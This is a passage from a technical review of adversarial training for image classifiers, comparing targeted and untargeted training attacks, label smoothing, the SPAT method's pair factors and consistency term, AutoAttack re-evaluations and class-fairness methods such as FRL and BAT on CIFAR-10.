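They avoided untargeted one-step attacks because of label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the loss on the true label, so the perturbation carries information about that label. A network trained on such images can learn to recognize the perturbation instead of the object. It then does very well against FGSM but fails against attacks that produce other patterns. A related problem is gradient masking, where the loss surface becomes so jagged that an attack can't find a useful gradient.

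To test the alternatives, Wang and Zhang trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with one-step attacks, with and without a random start.

| Target in training | Random start | Clean images | FGSM | Seven-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untargeted) | No | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| None (untargeted) | Yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 48.0% |
| Least likely class | No | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
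| Least likely class | Yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 36.0% |
| Most confusing class | No | 86.4% | 70.7% | 40.3% |
| Most confusing class | Yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 48.4% |

The first network classified nearly every attacked image correctly but only 55.2% of the clean ones, a clear sign of label leaking. Aiming at the least likely class produced the same failure, even though that attack uses the true label only to rule it out as a target. So information about the true label in the gradient can't be the whole explanation. Recent work on one-step training usually calls this sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks "catastrophic overfitting".

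A random start prevented the failure for both the untargeted and the least-likely attack. With a random start, targeting the most confusing class was only slightly better than using no target, at 48.4% compared with 48.0% under seven-step PGD and 43.4% compared with 42.9% under PGD-20. The gradient identity predicts a small difference because an untargeted attack already puts most of its weight on the leading wrong class.

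Training toward the least likely class was much worse, at 36.0%. Wang and Zhang attribute this to a weak attack. On the network trained with untargeted attacks and a random start, accuracy was 55.4% after one step toward the most confusing class and 75.5% after one step toward the least likely class. A small change seldom turns an image into something that looks very different. The low score may therefore come from either the class pair or the weaker attack, since the experiment changes both. Separating the two effects would require training on attacks of equal strength toward similar and dissimilar classes.

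### Labels that favor the hard pair

Bilateral adversarial training also alters the label, which is usually 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. If the label is instead a list of values y′_j that add up to one, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit of class j becomes p_j − y′_j, so giving a wrong class some of the label reduces that class's weight in the update.

Wang and Zhang take a little of the label from the true class and distribute it among the wrong ones. The share of each wrong class is proportional to

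log p_m − log p_j + 0.01

with probabilities from the clean image, where m is again the most confusing class. That class gets almost nothing and the least likely class gets the most. They limit the total so that the true class keeps at least nine times as much as any other.

For the dog photograph, this gives a label of 85.8% dog, 0.02% cat, 4.7% horse and 9.5% truck. With the attacked probabilities from before, the weights are 0.45 for cat, 0.03 for horse and −0.08 for truck. The update raises truck's logit because its label value is higher than its predicted probability. These weights favor the hard pair more strongly than those of any of the four losses in the table of derivatives.

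Under PGD-20, the altered labels looked far more useful than the choice of target. They raised robust accuracy from 43.4% to 55.3%, while ordinary label smoothing reached 53.3%. Adding them to standard multi-step training raised its score from 47.6% to 53.2%. On CIFAR-100, however, the complete method scored 20.6% against a 100-step attack on the margin loss, lower than the 24.5% for standard adversarial training.

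AutoAttack then reversed the CIFAR-10 result as well. Croce and Hein tested two of Wang and Zhang's models:

| Test | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in the original paper | 58.6% | 66.9% |
| Untargeted APGD on cross-entropy | 59.09% | 69.62% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 33.61% | 29.73% |
| AutoAttack | 29.35% | 26.93% |

Both models are far less robust than Mądry and colleagues' model, and the one with the higher reported score is the less robust of the two. A better search using the cross-entropy loss did not reveal this weakness, but attacks aimed at specified classes cut the scores by about half. Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect with heavy label smoothing, which raised the PGD score without making the model more robust.

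These AutoAttack scores are for the complete method, so they don't show how a network trained only with the most confusing target would score. The evidence for that target's half-point advantage over untargeted attacks comes only from PGD-20.

### Random targets

A network trained only on attacks toward similar classes may be less protected against attacks toward dissimilar ones. Wang and Zhang's ImageNet results are consistent with this. They compared two ResNet-152 networks. They had trained their own on attacks toward the most confusing class, using the altered labels, and Cihang Xie and colleagues had trained the other on attacks toward random classes. The perturbation limit was 16/255, and each test attack took 100 steps.

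| Training target | Untargeted attack | Attack toward a random class |
|---|---|---|
| Most confusing class | 7.4% | 26.6% |
| Random class | 7.3% | 41.7% |

The two networks were equally weak against untargeted attacks, but the one trained on random targets did 15 points better when the attack also had a random target. Wang and Zhang suggest that this match between training and test may explain the gap. They also point out that the other network was trained with 30-step attacks and about ten times as much computation, so the choice of target may account for only part of the gap. The difference matters to someone worried about a specific wrong label, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit, but not for robust accuracy under untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as a success for the attack.

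Levi and Kontorovich (2023), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, prefer random targets for a different reason. Their method, DBAT, gives every class a second output for its attacked images, such as "attacked dog". This output counts as dog at test time, like the dummy class in the defence that Yu and colleagues studied. The attacked images must therefore define a class of their own. Levi and Kontorovich argue that untargeted attacks on dogs would cover only a few small regions of that class, while attacks toward random classes give it more variety. An untargeted attack could also end in "attacked dog", which isn't an error, so their training attack picks a target from the 18 outputs that belong to other classes.

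They tested the choice on a WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-10, then tried random targets with standard adversarial training and TRADES. The AutoAttack runs on DBAT accounted for the merging of the two dog outputs and left 40.08% accuracy, compared with 50.31% for attacks that ignored the merging.

| Method | Target in training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBAT | Random | 95.01% | 40.08% |
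| DBAT | Least likely | 95.67% | 34.42% |
| DBAT | None (untargeted) | 92.18% | 44.13% |
| Standard | Random | About 88% | 45.94% |
| Standard | None (untargeted) | 85.10% | 51.52% |
| TRADES | Random | 85.99% | 52.32% |
| TRADES | None (untargeted) | 84.92% | 53.08% |

Untargeted training gave the highest robust accuracy and the lowest clean accuracy with all three methods. The table understates how well random targets can work for DBAT. When Levi and Kontorovich gave the loss on attacked images four times the weight, the random-target model reached 93.24% on clean images and 44.47% under AutoAttack, slightly ahead of the untargeted model on both. The untargeted model might also improve with a different weight.

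### Whether hard pairs are the ones that matter

Hou and colleagues want training to neglect "redundant information from easy class pairs". Levi and Kontorovich's results partly support this. When they chose attack targets at random, only about one in nine attacks on a dog aimed at cat, and standard adversarial training lost 5.58 points under AutoAttack. For DBAT, aiming at the least likely class was even worse than choosing targets at random. Training on attacks that rarely target similar classes lowers robustness, though Wang and Zhang's experiment showed that these attacks are also weaker.

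That supports keeping hard pairs prominent, which untargeted attacks and cross-entropy already do, but it doesn't show that raising cat's share from 82% toward 100% would help. In the most direct comparison, untargeted attacks and attacks toward the most confusing class differed by half a point under PGD-20, and there is no AutoAttack result. MART and bilateral adversarial training both concentrate more on the leading pair, but MART's apparent advantage over TRADES and bilateral training's apparent advantage over standard training both disappeared under targeted attacks.

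TRADES also fits poorly with the view that easy pairs are redundant. With random targets, most of its training attacks aimed at classes other than the most similar one, yet it lost only 0.76 points under AutoAttack. Its divergence term penalizes any change in the prediction and has six times the weight of the clean loss, so an attack that shifts the prediction for a dog image only slightly toward truck may still teach the model to keep its predictions stable.

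## Self-paced reweighting of class pairs

Cross-entropy already gives hard pairs most of the weight in training. SPAT, the method that Hou and colleagues proposed, tries to give them more. Its loss has the same two parts as TRADES, an accuracy term on the clean image and a robustness term that compares the clean prediction with the attacked one:

L = L_acc + λ · L_rob, with λ = 6

In the accuracy term, SPAT replaces ordinary logits with angles and multiplies each class's logit by a factor that depends on its angle. In the robustness term, it adds a penalty to the KL divergence. "Self-paced" means that the factors change with the model's angles as it learns.

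### Normalised cross-entropy

If every prototype has length 1 and every representation has length s, the logit of class j is

z_j = s · cos θ_j

Cross-entropy on these logits is called normalised cross-entropy. With ordinary cross-entropy, a network can lower its loss by making the representations longer, which raises its confidence without changing any decision. When both lengths are fixed, it can lower the loss only by changing the angles.

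The scale s limits how confident the model can be. With ten equally spaced prototypes, an image that lies exactly on its class's prototype has a cosine of 1 with that prototype and −1/9 with each of the others. The true class then gets 25% of the probability at s = 1, 97% at s = 5 and over 99.9% at s = 10. Hou and colleagues use s = 5 for ResNet-18.

Hypersphere embedding, the method of Pang and colleagues, uses the same normalisation with a larger scale. They argue it also makes training attacks more efficient. An attack on ordinary cross-entropy uses part of its allowed perturbation to change the length of the representation, which can't change the predicted label if the last layer has no bias terms. When they attacked an ordinarily trained WideResNet-34-10 with two steps of PGD, accuracy fell to 50.37%. Normalising the representation inside the attack's loss lowered it further, to 33.75%.

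### The pair factors

SPAT multiplies the logit of the true class y by g_y and the logit of each wrong class j by g_j:

g_y = 1 − cos θ_y + β

g_j = cos θ_j + β

L_acc = −log [ exp(g_y s cos θ_y) / ( exp(g_y s cos θ_y) + Σ_(j≠y) exp(g_j s cos θ_j) ) ]

The true class gets a large factor when the image is far from that class's prototype, and a wrong class gets a large factor when the image is close to that wrong class's prototype. β is a small constant, 0.2 by default.

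Suppose a dog photograph has a cosine of 0.6 with dog, 0.5 with cat and −0.1 with truck. The last two columns below give the derivative of the loss with respect to each cosine, with the factors held constant. A positive value means training lowers the cosine.

| Class | Cosine | Factor | Probability without factors | Probability with factors | Push without factors | Push with factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
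| Dog | 0.6 | 0.6 | 61.1% | 47.4% | −1.95 | −1.58 |
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.7 | 37.1% | 45.1% | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| Truck | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8% | 7.5% | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Cat's share of the wrong-class push rises only from 95.3% to 97.7%. Its absolute push falls by about 15% because cat's factor is below 1, while truck's falls by about 60%. The method therefore favors the hard pair by weakening the easy pair more.

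Cat's share changes little because the factors have two opposing effects. They shrink the logits, which evens out the probabilities and raises truck's. They also multiply each class's push, and here cat's factor is seven times truck's. Together, these effects raise the ratio of cat's push to truck's from 20 to 42.

The same ratio matters more when there are more easy classes. If the photograph also has a cosine of −0.1 with seven further classes, as it might on CIFAR-10, the factors raise cat's share from 72% to 84%. But for this image, a developer could get the same shift without any factors by raising s from 5 to about 6.2, which moderately lowers the softmax temperature.

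### Side effects of the formula

Hou and colleagues add β to keep the factors from reaching zero. This works for the true class, whose factor is never below β, but a wrong class's factor still reaches zero when its cosine is −β and turns negative when the cosine is lower.

A negative factor times a negative cosine gives a positive logit. With β = 0.2 and s = 5, a truck prototype at a cosine of −0.5 has a factor of −0.3 and a logit of 0.75, higher than that of a class at a cosine of 0.2. The push also changes sign, so training moves the truck prototype toward the dog. Even the invented dog photograph from the start of the discussion, with a cosine of −0.32 to truck, would be affected. Hou and colleagues give 0 as the ideal cosine for a wrong class, so pulling strongly negative values back toward 0 may fit their aim. However, they describe the factors only as raising or lowering a pair's contribution.

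Another side effect is that the factors raise the loss on images that the model already classifies well. For example, with ten equally spaced classes and an image exactly on its own prototype, the true class has a probability of 97% without the factors. With the factors, the true class has a factor of 0.2 and its logit drops from 5 to 1, so its probability is only 24%. The image still gets the right label, but its loss rises from 0.03 to 1.42.

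This weakens the distinction between hard and easy images. The table compares the ten-class dog photograph, which has cat as a close rival, with an easier photograph whose cosine is 0.9 with dog and −0.1 with every other class.

| Image | Loss without factors | Loss with factors | Push on the dog cosine without factors | Push with factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rival | 0.61 | 1.17 | 2.29 | 2.07 |
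| No close rival | 0.06 | 1.17 | 0.29 | 1.03 |

Without the factors, the hard image pulls about eight times as strongly as the easy one. With them, it pulls only twice as strongly, and the two losses are almost equal. In this ten-class example, SPAT gives the hard pair more weight within an image but easy images more weight within a batch. *Adversarial Training for Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hou, 2022), the master's thesis that contains an earlier version of SPAT, describes the opposite aim for easy images. In its two-class task, the factors are meant to reduce the relative loss of images whose similarity to the true class is above 0.6.

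All these pushes assume that training treats the factors as constants, but Hou and colleagues don't specify this in their text or pseudocode. If gradients also pass through the factors, the true class's logit is s · cos θ · (1.2 − cos θ), which is highest at a cosine of 0.6 and falls beyond it. Training would then push a dog image with a cosine of 0.9 away from the dog prototype. In the three-class example, dog's cosine is 0.6 and truck's is at the lowest point of its curve, so neither would get any push and the update would only lower cat's cosine.

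A network trained that way could still label images correctly, since a cosine of 0.6 for the correct class is enough if the others are lower. So one can't tell from good accuracy which version produced the results. Anyone who reimplements SPAT from the formulas has to choose whether to hold the factors constant and whether to cut off negative ones, and these choices lead to different training methods.

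### Circle loss

The factors have nearly the same form as the weights that Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Circle Loss*, had proposed for face recognition and image retrieval. Hou and colleagues don't cite that work. Circle loss also raises an image's similarity s_p to its own class and lowers its similarity s_n to others, with the weights

α_p = [1 + m − s_p]₊ and α_n = [s_n + m]₊

where [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero. If m equals β, these are SPAT's factors with the cut-off added.

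Sun and colleagues designed Circle loss for a different problem. Common losses depend on the difference s_n − s_p, so they push equally hard on both similarities. If both are 0.8, the image is already close to its own class but equally close to another. With m = 0.2, Circle loss gives s_n a weight of 1 and s_p a weight of 0.4, so it mainly pushes the image away from the other class.

Before they add margins, their loss for a single true class is the same as SPAT's accuracy term apart from the cut-off. The final version subtracts a margin from each similarity, so that the logit of the true class is

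γ · (1 + m − s_p) · (s_p − 1 + m) = γ · ( m² − (1 − s_p)² )

where γ plays the role of s. This is highest when s_p is exactly 1. The corresponding expression for a wrong class is lowest when s_n is 0. In two-class problems, the decision boundary is an arc of a circle, hence the name.

The margins make Circle loss less sensitive to whether gradients pass through its weights. The gradients that Sun and colleagues give treat the weights as constants. If gradients also passed through the weights, the loss would still be lowest at a similarity of 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. SPAT's accuracy term has no margins, so it would instead be lowest at 0.6 and −0.1.

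Sun and colleagues also address the low probabilities. They drop the goal of classifying an image with high probability and optimize the similarities themselves. The 24% in the ten-class example is therefore not a failure in itself, but it matters for SPAT because it changes how much weight easy images get.

### The consistency term

SPAT's robustness term combines the KL divergence from TRADES with a second penalty:

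L_rob = α · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) + Σ_j [ f_j(x) · log( f_j(x) / f_j(x′) ) ]²

Here x′ is the attacked image, and α is 0.2 by default. Hou and colleagues reason that, in a robust model, an image should be similar to the same classes before and after an attack. They want each cosine to stay the same, and since equal cosines give equal probabilities, they penalise changes in the probabilities.

They also argue, incorrectly, that the KL divergence doesn't impose this requirement. The divergence is zero only when every class has the same probability in both predictions. The two penalties have the same minimum but increase differently as the predictions move away from it.

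For very small changes in the predicted probabilities, the KL divergence is approximately the sum of (f_j(x′) − f_j(x))² / 2f_j(x), and the new penalty is approximately the same sum without the division. If a model assigns a clean dog photograph a probability of 11.7% for cat and 0.2% for truck, a tiny change in truck's probability adds about 55 times as much to the KL divergence as an equal change in cat's. Both changes add the same amount to the new penalty, so it puts relatively more weight on hard pairs, such as dog and cat, than the KL divergence does.

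Little of this difference remains after a large change. The table uses the photograph from the comparison of training losses. An attack changed its probabilities from 86.5% dog, 11.7% cat, 1.6% horse and 0.2% truck to 45% dog, 45% cat, 8% horse and 2% truck. The last two columns are derivatives with respect to the attacked logits.

| Class | f log(f / f′) | Squared | KL divergence | Consistency term |
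|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.565 | 0.319 | −0.415 | −0.555 |
| Cat | −0.158 | 0.025 | 0.333 | 0.460 |
| Horse | −0.026 | 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.076 |
| Truck | −0.005 | 0.00002 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

Cat gets 83% of the wrong-class weight under the consistency term, 80% under the KL divergence and 82% under plain cross-entropy. More than 90% of the consistency term's value comes from dog, the true class. On an image like this one, the term mostly stops the attack from lowering the probability of the class the model first chose, and it divides weight among the wrong classes much as cross-entropy does.

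### The training loop

For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, SPAT does the following:

1. It adds a little random noise to each image, which gives the robustness term a gradient to follow.
2. It takes ten PGD steps of 2/255 that raise the robustness term, keeping the total change within 8/255.
3. It computes the whole loss on the clean and attacked images and updates the weights.

Training runs for 100 passes through the data, and the learning rate falls tenfold after the 75th and 90th.

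The pair factors apply only to the accuracy term, which uses only clean images, and they play no part in generating the attack. Hou and colleagues want the model to learn from images that attacks have pushed toward similar classes, but those images enter the loss only through the robustness term, which has no pair factors. The factors train the model to separate clean images of dogs from clean images of cats, and any benefit under attack has to come from that.

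### What each part contributes

Hou and colleagues removed parts of SPAT in turn and tested each version on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

| Version | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPAT | 84.26% | 59.56% |
| Without pair factors | 82.49% | 58.74% |
| Without the consistency term | 84.01% | 56.14% |
| Without either | 83.33% | 54.58% |
| Plain instead of normalised cross-entropy | 82.86% | 53.55% |
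| Plain cross-entropy, without either (TRADES) | 82.12% | 51.82% |

The paper describes removing the pair factors as setting them to 0, but that would make every logit 0, give every class a probability of 10%, and leave the accuracy term with no gradient. The intended value must be 1, which gives ordinary normalised cross-entropy.

The full method scores 7.74 points higher than TRADES under PGD-20. Added in order, normalisation contributes 2.76 points, the new robustness term 4.16 and the pair factors 0.82. If the factors are added before the robustness term, they contribute 1.56 points and the robustness term 3.42. The factors therefore account for between 11% and 20% of the gain, although of the three parts they reweight pairs most directly.

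Normalisation matters beyond its 2.76-point gain because it also makes the other changes more effective. The factors and the new robustness term together add 4.98 points with normalised cross-entropy, compared with only 1.73 with plain cross-entropy.

The factors look more useful on clean images, where they add 1.77 points to the full method. This fits their place in the accuracy term, but part of the effect could come from their size, because factors below 1 soften the whole term. Hou and colleagues didn't try training with one constant factor for all classes, such as 0.6, a test that would show whether the differences between pairs matter.

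Their other experiments varied the constants one at a time. The effect of β bears most directly on the pair factors. The table gives the change, in percentage points, from the version without pair factors:

| β | Change in clean accuracy | Change under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.54 | −0.86 |
| 0.2 | +1.77 | +0.82 |
| 0.4 | +1.32 | +0.90 |
| 0.6 | +0.17 | −1.12 |

With β at 0 or 0.6, the factors make the model less robust under PGD-20 than it is without them. The two middle values improve robustness by less than a point.

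The scale has a much larger effect. Raising s from 1 to 10 increased PGD-20 accuracy from 49.52% to 61.02% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.57% to 81.24%. Raising α also increased robustness and lowered clean accuracy. Even with α at 0, which removes the KL divergence from the consistency term, the model reached 58.32% PGD-20 accuracy.

The 0.82-point effect is also smaller than the 1.23-point difference between two reported results for the same method. SPAT scored 59.56% under PGD-20 in the main result of Hou's thesis, which the ablations match, but 58.33% in the main results of the later article, with the same stated settings. The article mentions four runs with standard deviations under half a point, so the lower figure may be an average and the earlier one a single good run. The five other methods that appear in both comparisons have identical scores in each.

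### From PGD-20 to AutoAttack

The ablations used only the PGD-20 attack. Hou and colleagues also report stronger tests of the complete method. In the table, "C&W" is an attack that uses the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner.

| Method, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.35% | 46.70% | 45.73% | 48.62% | 46.90% |
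| TRADES | 82.12% | 51.82% | 50.21% | 49.96% | 47.32% |
| MART | 83.08% | 54.87% | 52.97% | 51.23% | 47.87% |
| SPAT | 84.08% | 58.33% | 58.11% | 50.60% | 48.09% |

SPAT's lead over TRADES shrinks from 6.51 points under PGD-20 to 0.77 under AutoAttack. Its lead over MART shrinks from 3.46 points to 0.22, a gap that variation between runs could explain. The strongest claim these figures support for SPAT is that it matches the robust accuracy of TRADES with about two points more clean accuracy.

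Most of SPAT's apparent advantage disappears when the attack uses a different loss. SPAT drops 7.7 points when the attack switches from PGD-20 to the margin loss, while TRADES drops 1.9. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowers SPAT's result by only 0.2 points, so the problem isn't that the attack stops too early.

The small scale is a likely cause. At s = 5, a cross-entropy attack on the ten-class dog photograph puts 72% of the wrong-class weight on cat and spreads the rest over the other eight wrong classes, while a margin attack puts all of it on cat. Tian and colleagues found the same weakness in hypersphere embedding, where sharpening the logits lowered PGD accuracy by ten points. Attacking SPAT with PGD on sharpened logits would be a quick test of this explanation.

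Hou and colleagues call the comparison with MART under the margin attack unfair because they consider the attack's objective the same as MART's training loss. The two are similar but not identical, and an attacker is free to use either. Hou and colleagues also describe the margin attack as the only attack on CIFAR-10 under which SPAT isn't the most robust method, but in their results MART also leads under FAB, with 48.62% to SPAT's 48.54%. In the thesis, SPAT led under FAB with 48.74%.

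Some of the scores are hard to reconcile. Standard adversarial training scores 1.17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-100. AutoAttack includes an improved PGD on the same loss, so it should nearly always give the lower score. SEAT, which averages a model's weights during training, scores 47.43% under AutoAttack but 45.70% under FAB alone, although AutoAttack includes a version of FAB.

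The AutoAttack score for standard training may be correct, since it is close to the 46.95% listed for the similar PreActResNet-18 in the table of typical scores. The PGD scores could then come from weights saved at a different point in training, in which case the PGD columns overstate SPAT's lead over standard training. Because the inconsistencies are larger than a point, SPAT's 0.77-point lead over TRADES is weak evidence that it is more robust.

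### The same gap in hypersphere embedding

We can use hypersphere embedding to check whether normalisation alone produces such a gap. Pang and colleagues added it to three training methods on a WideResNet-34-10, including adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between clean and attacked logits. The table gives the change in robust accuracy in percentage points. The feature attack works on the network's internal representation, and SPSA estimates a gradient from the model's outputs.

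| Method | PGD-20 | FAB | Feature attack | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | +5.39 | +3.22 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | +5.40 | +1.32 | −0.91 | −1.25 |
| TRADES | +5.54 | −0.08 | +3.04 | +0.30 |

All three methods gain more than five points under PGD-20, and none gains as much under any of the other three attacks. SPSA here uses the margin loss, so the scale of the logits doesn't affect it. But it is a much weaker test of robustness than PGD, and the small changes under it are weak evidence on their own.

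TRADES is the closest comparison for SPAT because SPAT builds on the same two-part loss. Normalisation added 5.54 points to TRADES under PGD-20 but nothing under FAB. SPAT's lead over TRADES under FAB is also small, at 0.33 points.

Pang and colleagues also tested the parts of the normalisation on standard adversarial training. Fixing only the length of the representation gave 54.46% accuracy under PGD-20, and fixing only the length of the prototypes gave 53.93%, both close to the 53.97% without normalisation. Fixing both gave 58.95%. If one length is free, the network can still make its logits large. With both fixed, the logits used in the attack lie between −1 and 1, so the attack pushes towards many classes at once. We would therefore expect this jump if much of the gain comes from a weaker attack, though training on angles could also have a real benefit.

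Some of the benefit is probably real for standard adversarial training. The gain is still 3.22 points under FAB, an attack that doesn't use cross-entropy. When Pang and colleagues ran 500 steps of PGD on the training loss with its full scale, the normalised model kept 52.54% accuracy, against 51.63% for the ordinary model under 500 steps of normal PGD. A WideResNet-34-10 with hypersphere embedding scored 53.16% under AutoAttack, but Pang and colleagues give no score for the same network trained without it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) later added two penalties on the angles, on the grounds that existing training losses didn't use the information in them.

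### Other datasets and a larger network

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, SPAT reached 96.64% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 96.24% for MART and 96.22% for TRADES. Hou and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on MNIST. They also attacked the CIFAR-10 models with adversarial images generated using an ordinary ResNet-101. SPAT had 84.07% accuracy under AutoAttack in this setting, almost as high as on clean images, but every method stayed above 81%, so this test barely distinguishes them.

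Hou and colleagues also measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with natural-looking damage such as fog, snow and blur. SPAT did best on seven of the eight types, usually by one or two points. At least one row looks like a copying error, because TRADES, MART and SPAT each have the same score for reduced contrast as for defocus. Pang and colleagues measured about 44% for reduced contrast and 80% for defocus on a TRADES model, so the 76.05% that Hou and colleagues report for TRADES on both is plausible only for defocus.

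The most favorable evidence for SPAT comes from the WideResNet-34-10, for which Hou and colleagues raised the scale to s = 9.

| Test, WideResNet-34-10 | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | MART | SPAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.80% | 86.36% | 84.76% | 85.13% |
| PGD-100 | 49.43% | 54.88% | 55.61% | 60.44% |
| C&W | 53.38% | 56.18% | 54.72% | 55.60% |
| AutoAttack | 48.46% | 53.40% | 51.40% | 54.92% |

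SPAT leads TRADES by 1.52 points under AutoAttack, twice its lead on the small network, but its clean accuracy is 1.23 points lower and it does slightly worse under the margin attack. Its accuracy drops 5.5 points from PGD-100 to AutoAttack, compared with 10.0 on the ResNet-18. A larger scale s should reduce that drop by concentrating the attack on fewer classes, but the network also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of s.

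Only the SPAT scores come from Hou and colleagues' own training runs. They copied the other scores from a 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues, who proposed another way of weighting individual images. Differences in the training schedule or the choice of checkpoint could explain a 1.5-point gap. Hou and colleagues also report no ablation for this network, so even if the gain is real, it could come from the normalisation or the consistency term rather than the pair factors.

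## Other ways to treat confusable classes

SPAT gives hard pairs more weight to raise a model's average robust accuracy. Most other methods that use class confusions try to raise the accuracy of the weakest class instead, because a model can have a good average and still have almost no protection for one class. For example, a traffic-sign classifier could resist most attacks but misclassify nearly every attacked stop sign.

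### Robustness differs between classes

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared a PreActResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images with one trained on PGD attacks at 8/255. The table gives the share of images each network misclassified.

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
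| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary network misclassified every attacked image, so adversarial training helps all four classes. But it protects about 66% of cars and only 17% of cats, and it lowers clean accuracy by 23.5 points for cats, compared with 4.3 for cars.

However, clean error grows by a slightly larger factor for cars (3.4) than for cats (3.1). Adversarial training might only enlarge existing differences, as any general loss of accuracy could. Xu and colleagues use a theoretical example to show that it can do more than that. Two classes form clouds of points centered on (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and the first is harder because it has twice the variance. An attack can move each coordinate by 0.5.

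With these values, the best straight boundary for clean points misclassifies 1.1% of the hard class and 0.8% of the easy one. The best boundary for attacked points misclassifies 1.5% of the hard class's clean points and 0.5% of the easy class's. The average error hardly changes, but it rises for the hard class and falls for the easy one. This happens because the attack brings the clouds closer together, which moves the best boundary toward the wider one. On CIFAR-10, the easy classes also lost clean accuracy, so the example explains at most part of the gap.

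The weakest classes seem to be weak mainly because of one another. Sun and colleagues removed automobile, frog, ship and truck from CIFAR-10 and retrained. The robust accuracy of the worst class rose only from 18.8% to 19.5%, even though attacks had four fewer wrong classes available.

To reduce the gap, Xu and colleagues proposed Fair Robust Learning (FRL). It measures two errors for each class on held-out images: the clean error, and the boundary error, which counts images that the model classifies correctly until an attack changes the label. Classes whose errors exceed the average by more than a set tolerance get a larger loss weight. A second version also raises the perturbation limit for class i during training:

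ε_i ← ε_i · exp( α (R_i − τ) )

Here R_i is the boundary error, τ the tolerance and α a step size. With both changes, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 17.3% to 30.5% for the worst class and from 43.6% to 47.3% on average, while clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.0%. A larger loss weight alone was less useful, because giving deer's boundary errors up to 4.5 times the usual weight reduced them but increased deer's clean errors. A larger perturbation limit for deer reduced its boundary errors without increasing its clean errors.

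Later methods do the opposite and give hard classes a smaller limit. One of them, CFA (2023), uses

ε_i = (λ + r_i) · ε

where r_i is the current robust accuracy of class i on the training images. With λ = 0.5 and the accuracies above, the limit would be about 5.4/255 for cats and 9.3/255 for cars. The reasoning is that a model can't learn to resist large changes to images it barely classifies correctly, and trying to do so costs accuracy elsewhere.

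### Favoring no wrong class

Sun and colleagues designed Balance Adversarial Training (BAT) to keep attacked images from being assigned to some classes far more often than to others.

BAT runs PGD on each image and stops when the label changes. It keeps the last version that the model classified correctly, x_c, and the first that it misclassified, x_a. Its loss is

L = CE( f(x_c), y ) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x_a) ) + α · [ KL( U ‖ f(x_c) ) + KL( U ‖ f(x_a) ) ]

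where U gives every class the same probability. The first two terms are TRADES with images near the decision boundary. The last part pulls the predictions on those images toward uniform.

With K classes, the derivative of KL(U ‖ f) with respect to the logit of class j is f_j − 1/K. Suppose there are ten classes and an image near the boundary has probabilities of 48% for dog and 47% for cat. The uniform term pushes dog's logit down with a weight of 0.38 and cat's with 0.37, and raises the logits of the classes below 10%, so it does little to separate dog from cat. On x_c, it has the same effect as ordinary label smoothing. With α = 0.1, for example, the combined gradient is 1.1 times that of a cross-entropy loss whose label gives the true class 91.8% and each wrong class 0.9%.

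Sun and colleagues tested BAT on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and PGD-20. The accuracies below are calculated from the error rates they report.

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | PGD-20, average | PGD-20, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.57% | 68.6% | 47.10% | 18.8% |
| TRADES | 84.21% | 63.7% | 52.61% | 26.2% |
| FRL, 7% tolerance | 84.90% | 72.5% | 48.74% | 23.8% |
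| BAT | 87.09% | 74.1% | 55.52% | 29.7% |

BAT leads in every column, but its ablation is hard to explain. Clean accuracy was 84.99% without the uniform terms. Adding only the x_c term lowered it to 83.26%, and adding only the x_a term lowered it to 82.54%, but adding both raised it to 87.09%. The terms may interact, but Sun and colleagues don't explain why two terms that each lower accuracy would raise it together.

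The advantage also disappeared when Medi and colleagues trained BAT themselves. Their version had 45.9% average robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.8% for TRADES, and both methods had 18.7% for the worst class. Label smoothing, which can make PGD overestimate robustness, is probably not the main reason the advantage disappeared, because the retrained BAT was already weaker than TRADES under PGD. Its average dropped 3.9 points between PGD and AutoAttack, not much more than the 3.1 points that TRADES lost.

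### Choosing the attack's target

Medi and colleagues interpret the same uneven confusions differently, arguing that untargeted training mostly strengthens classes that are already easy. For example, if dog and cat are close together and truck is far away, untargeted attacks push dogs toward cat and cats toward dog, but neither toward truck. They say training then moves the boundary away from truck, which makes truck even safer and leaves less room for dog and cat.

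The FAIR-TAT method replaces untargeted attacks with targeted ones. It chooses each target class at random, with a probability proportional to that class's false positive score, so classes that attract many errors become targets more often. It trains the model to give the attacked image its true label, and it uses CFA's rule for the perturbation limit.

The table gives Medi and colleagues' AutoAttack results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs. "CFA averaging" combines the model's weights from different points in training and takes the weakest class into account.

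| Method | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.7% | 15.4% |
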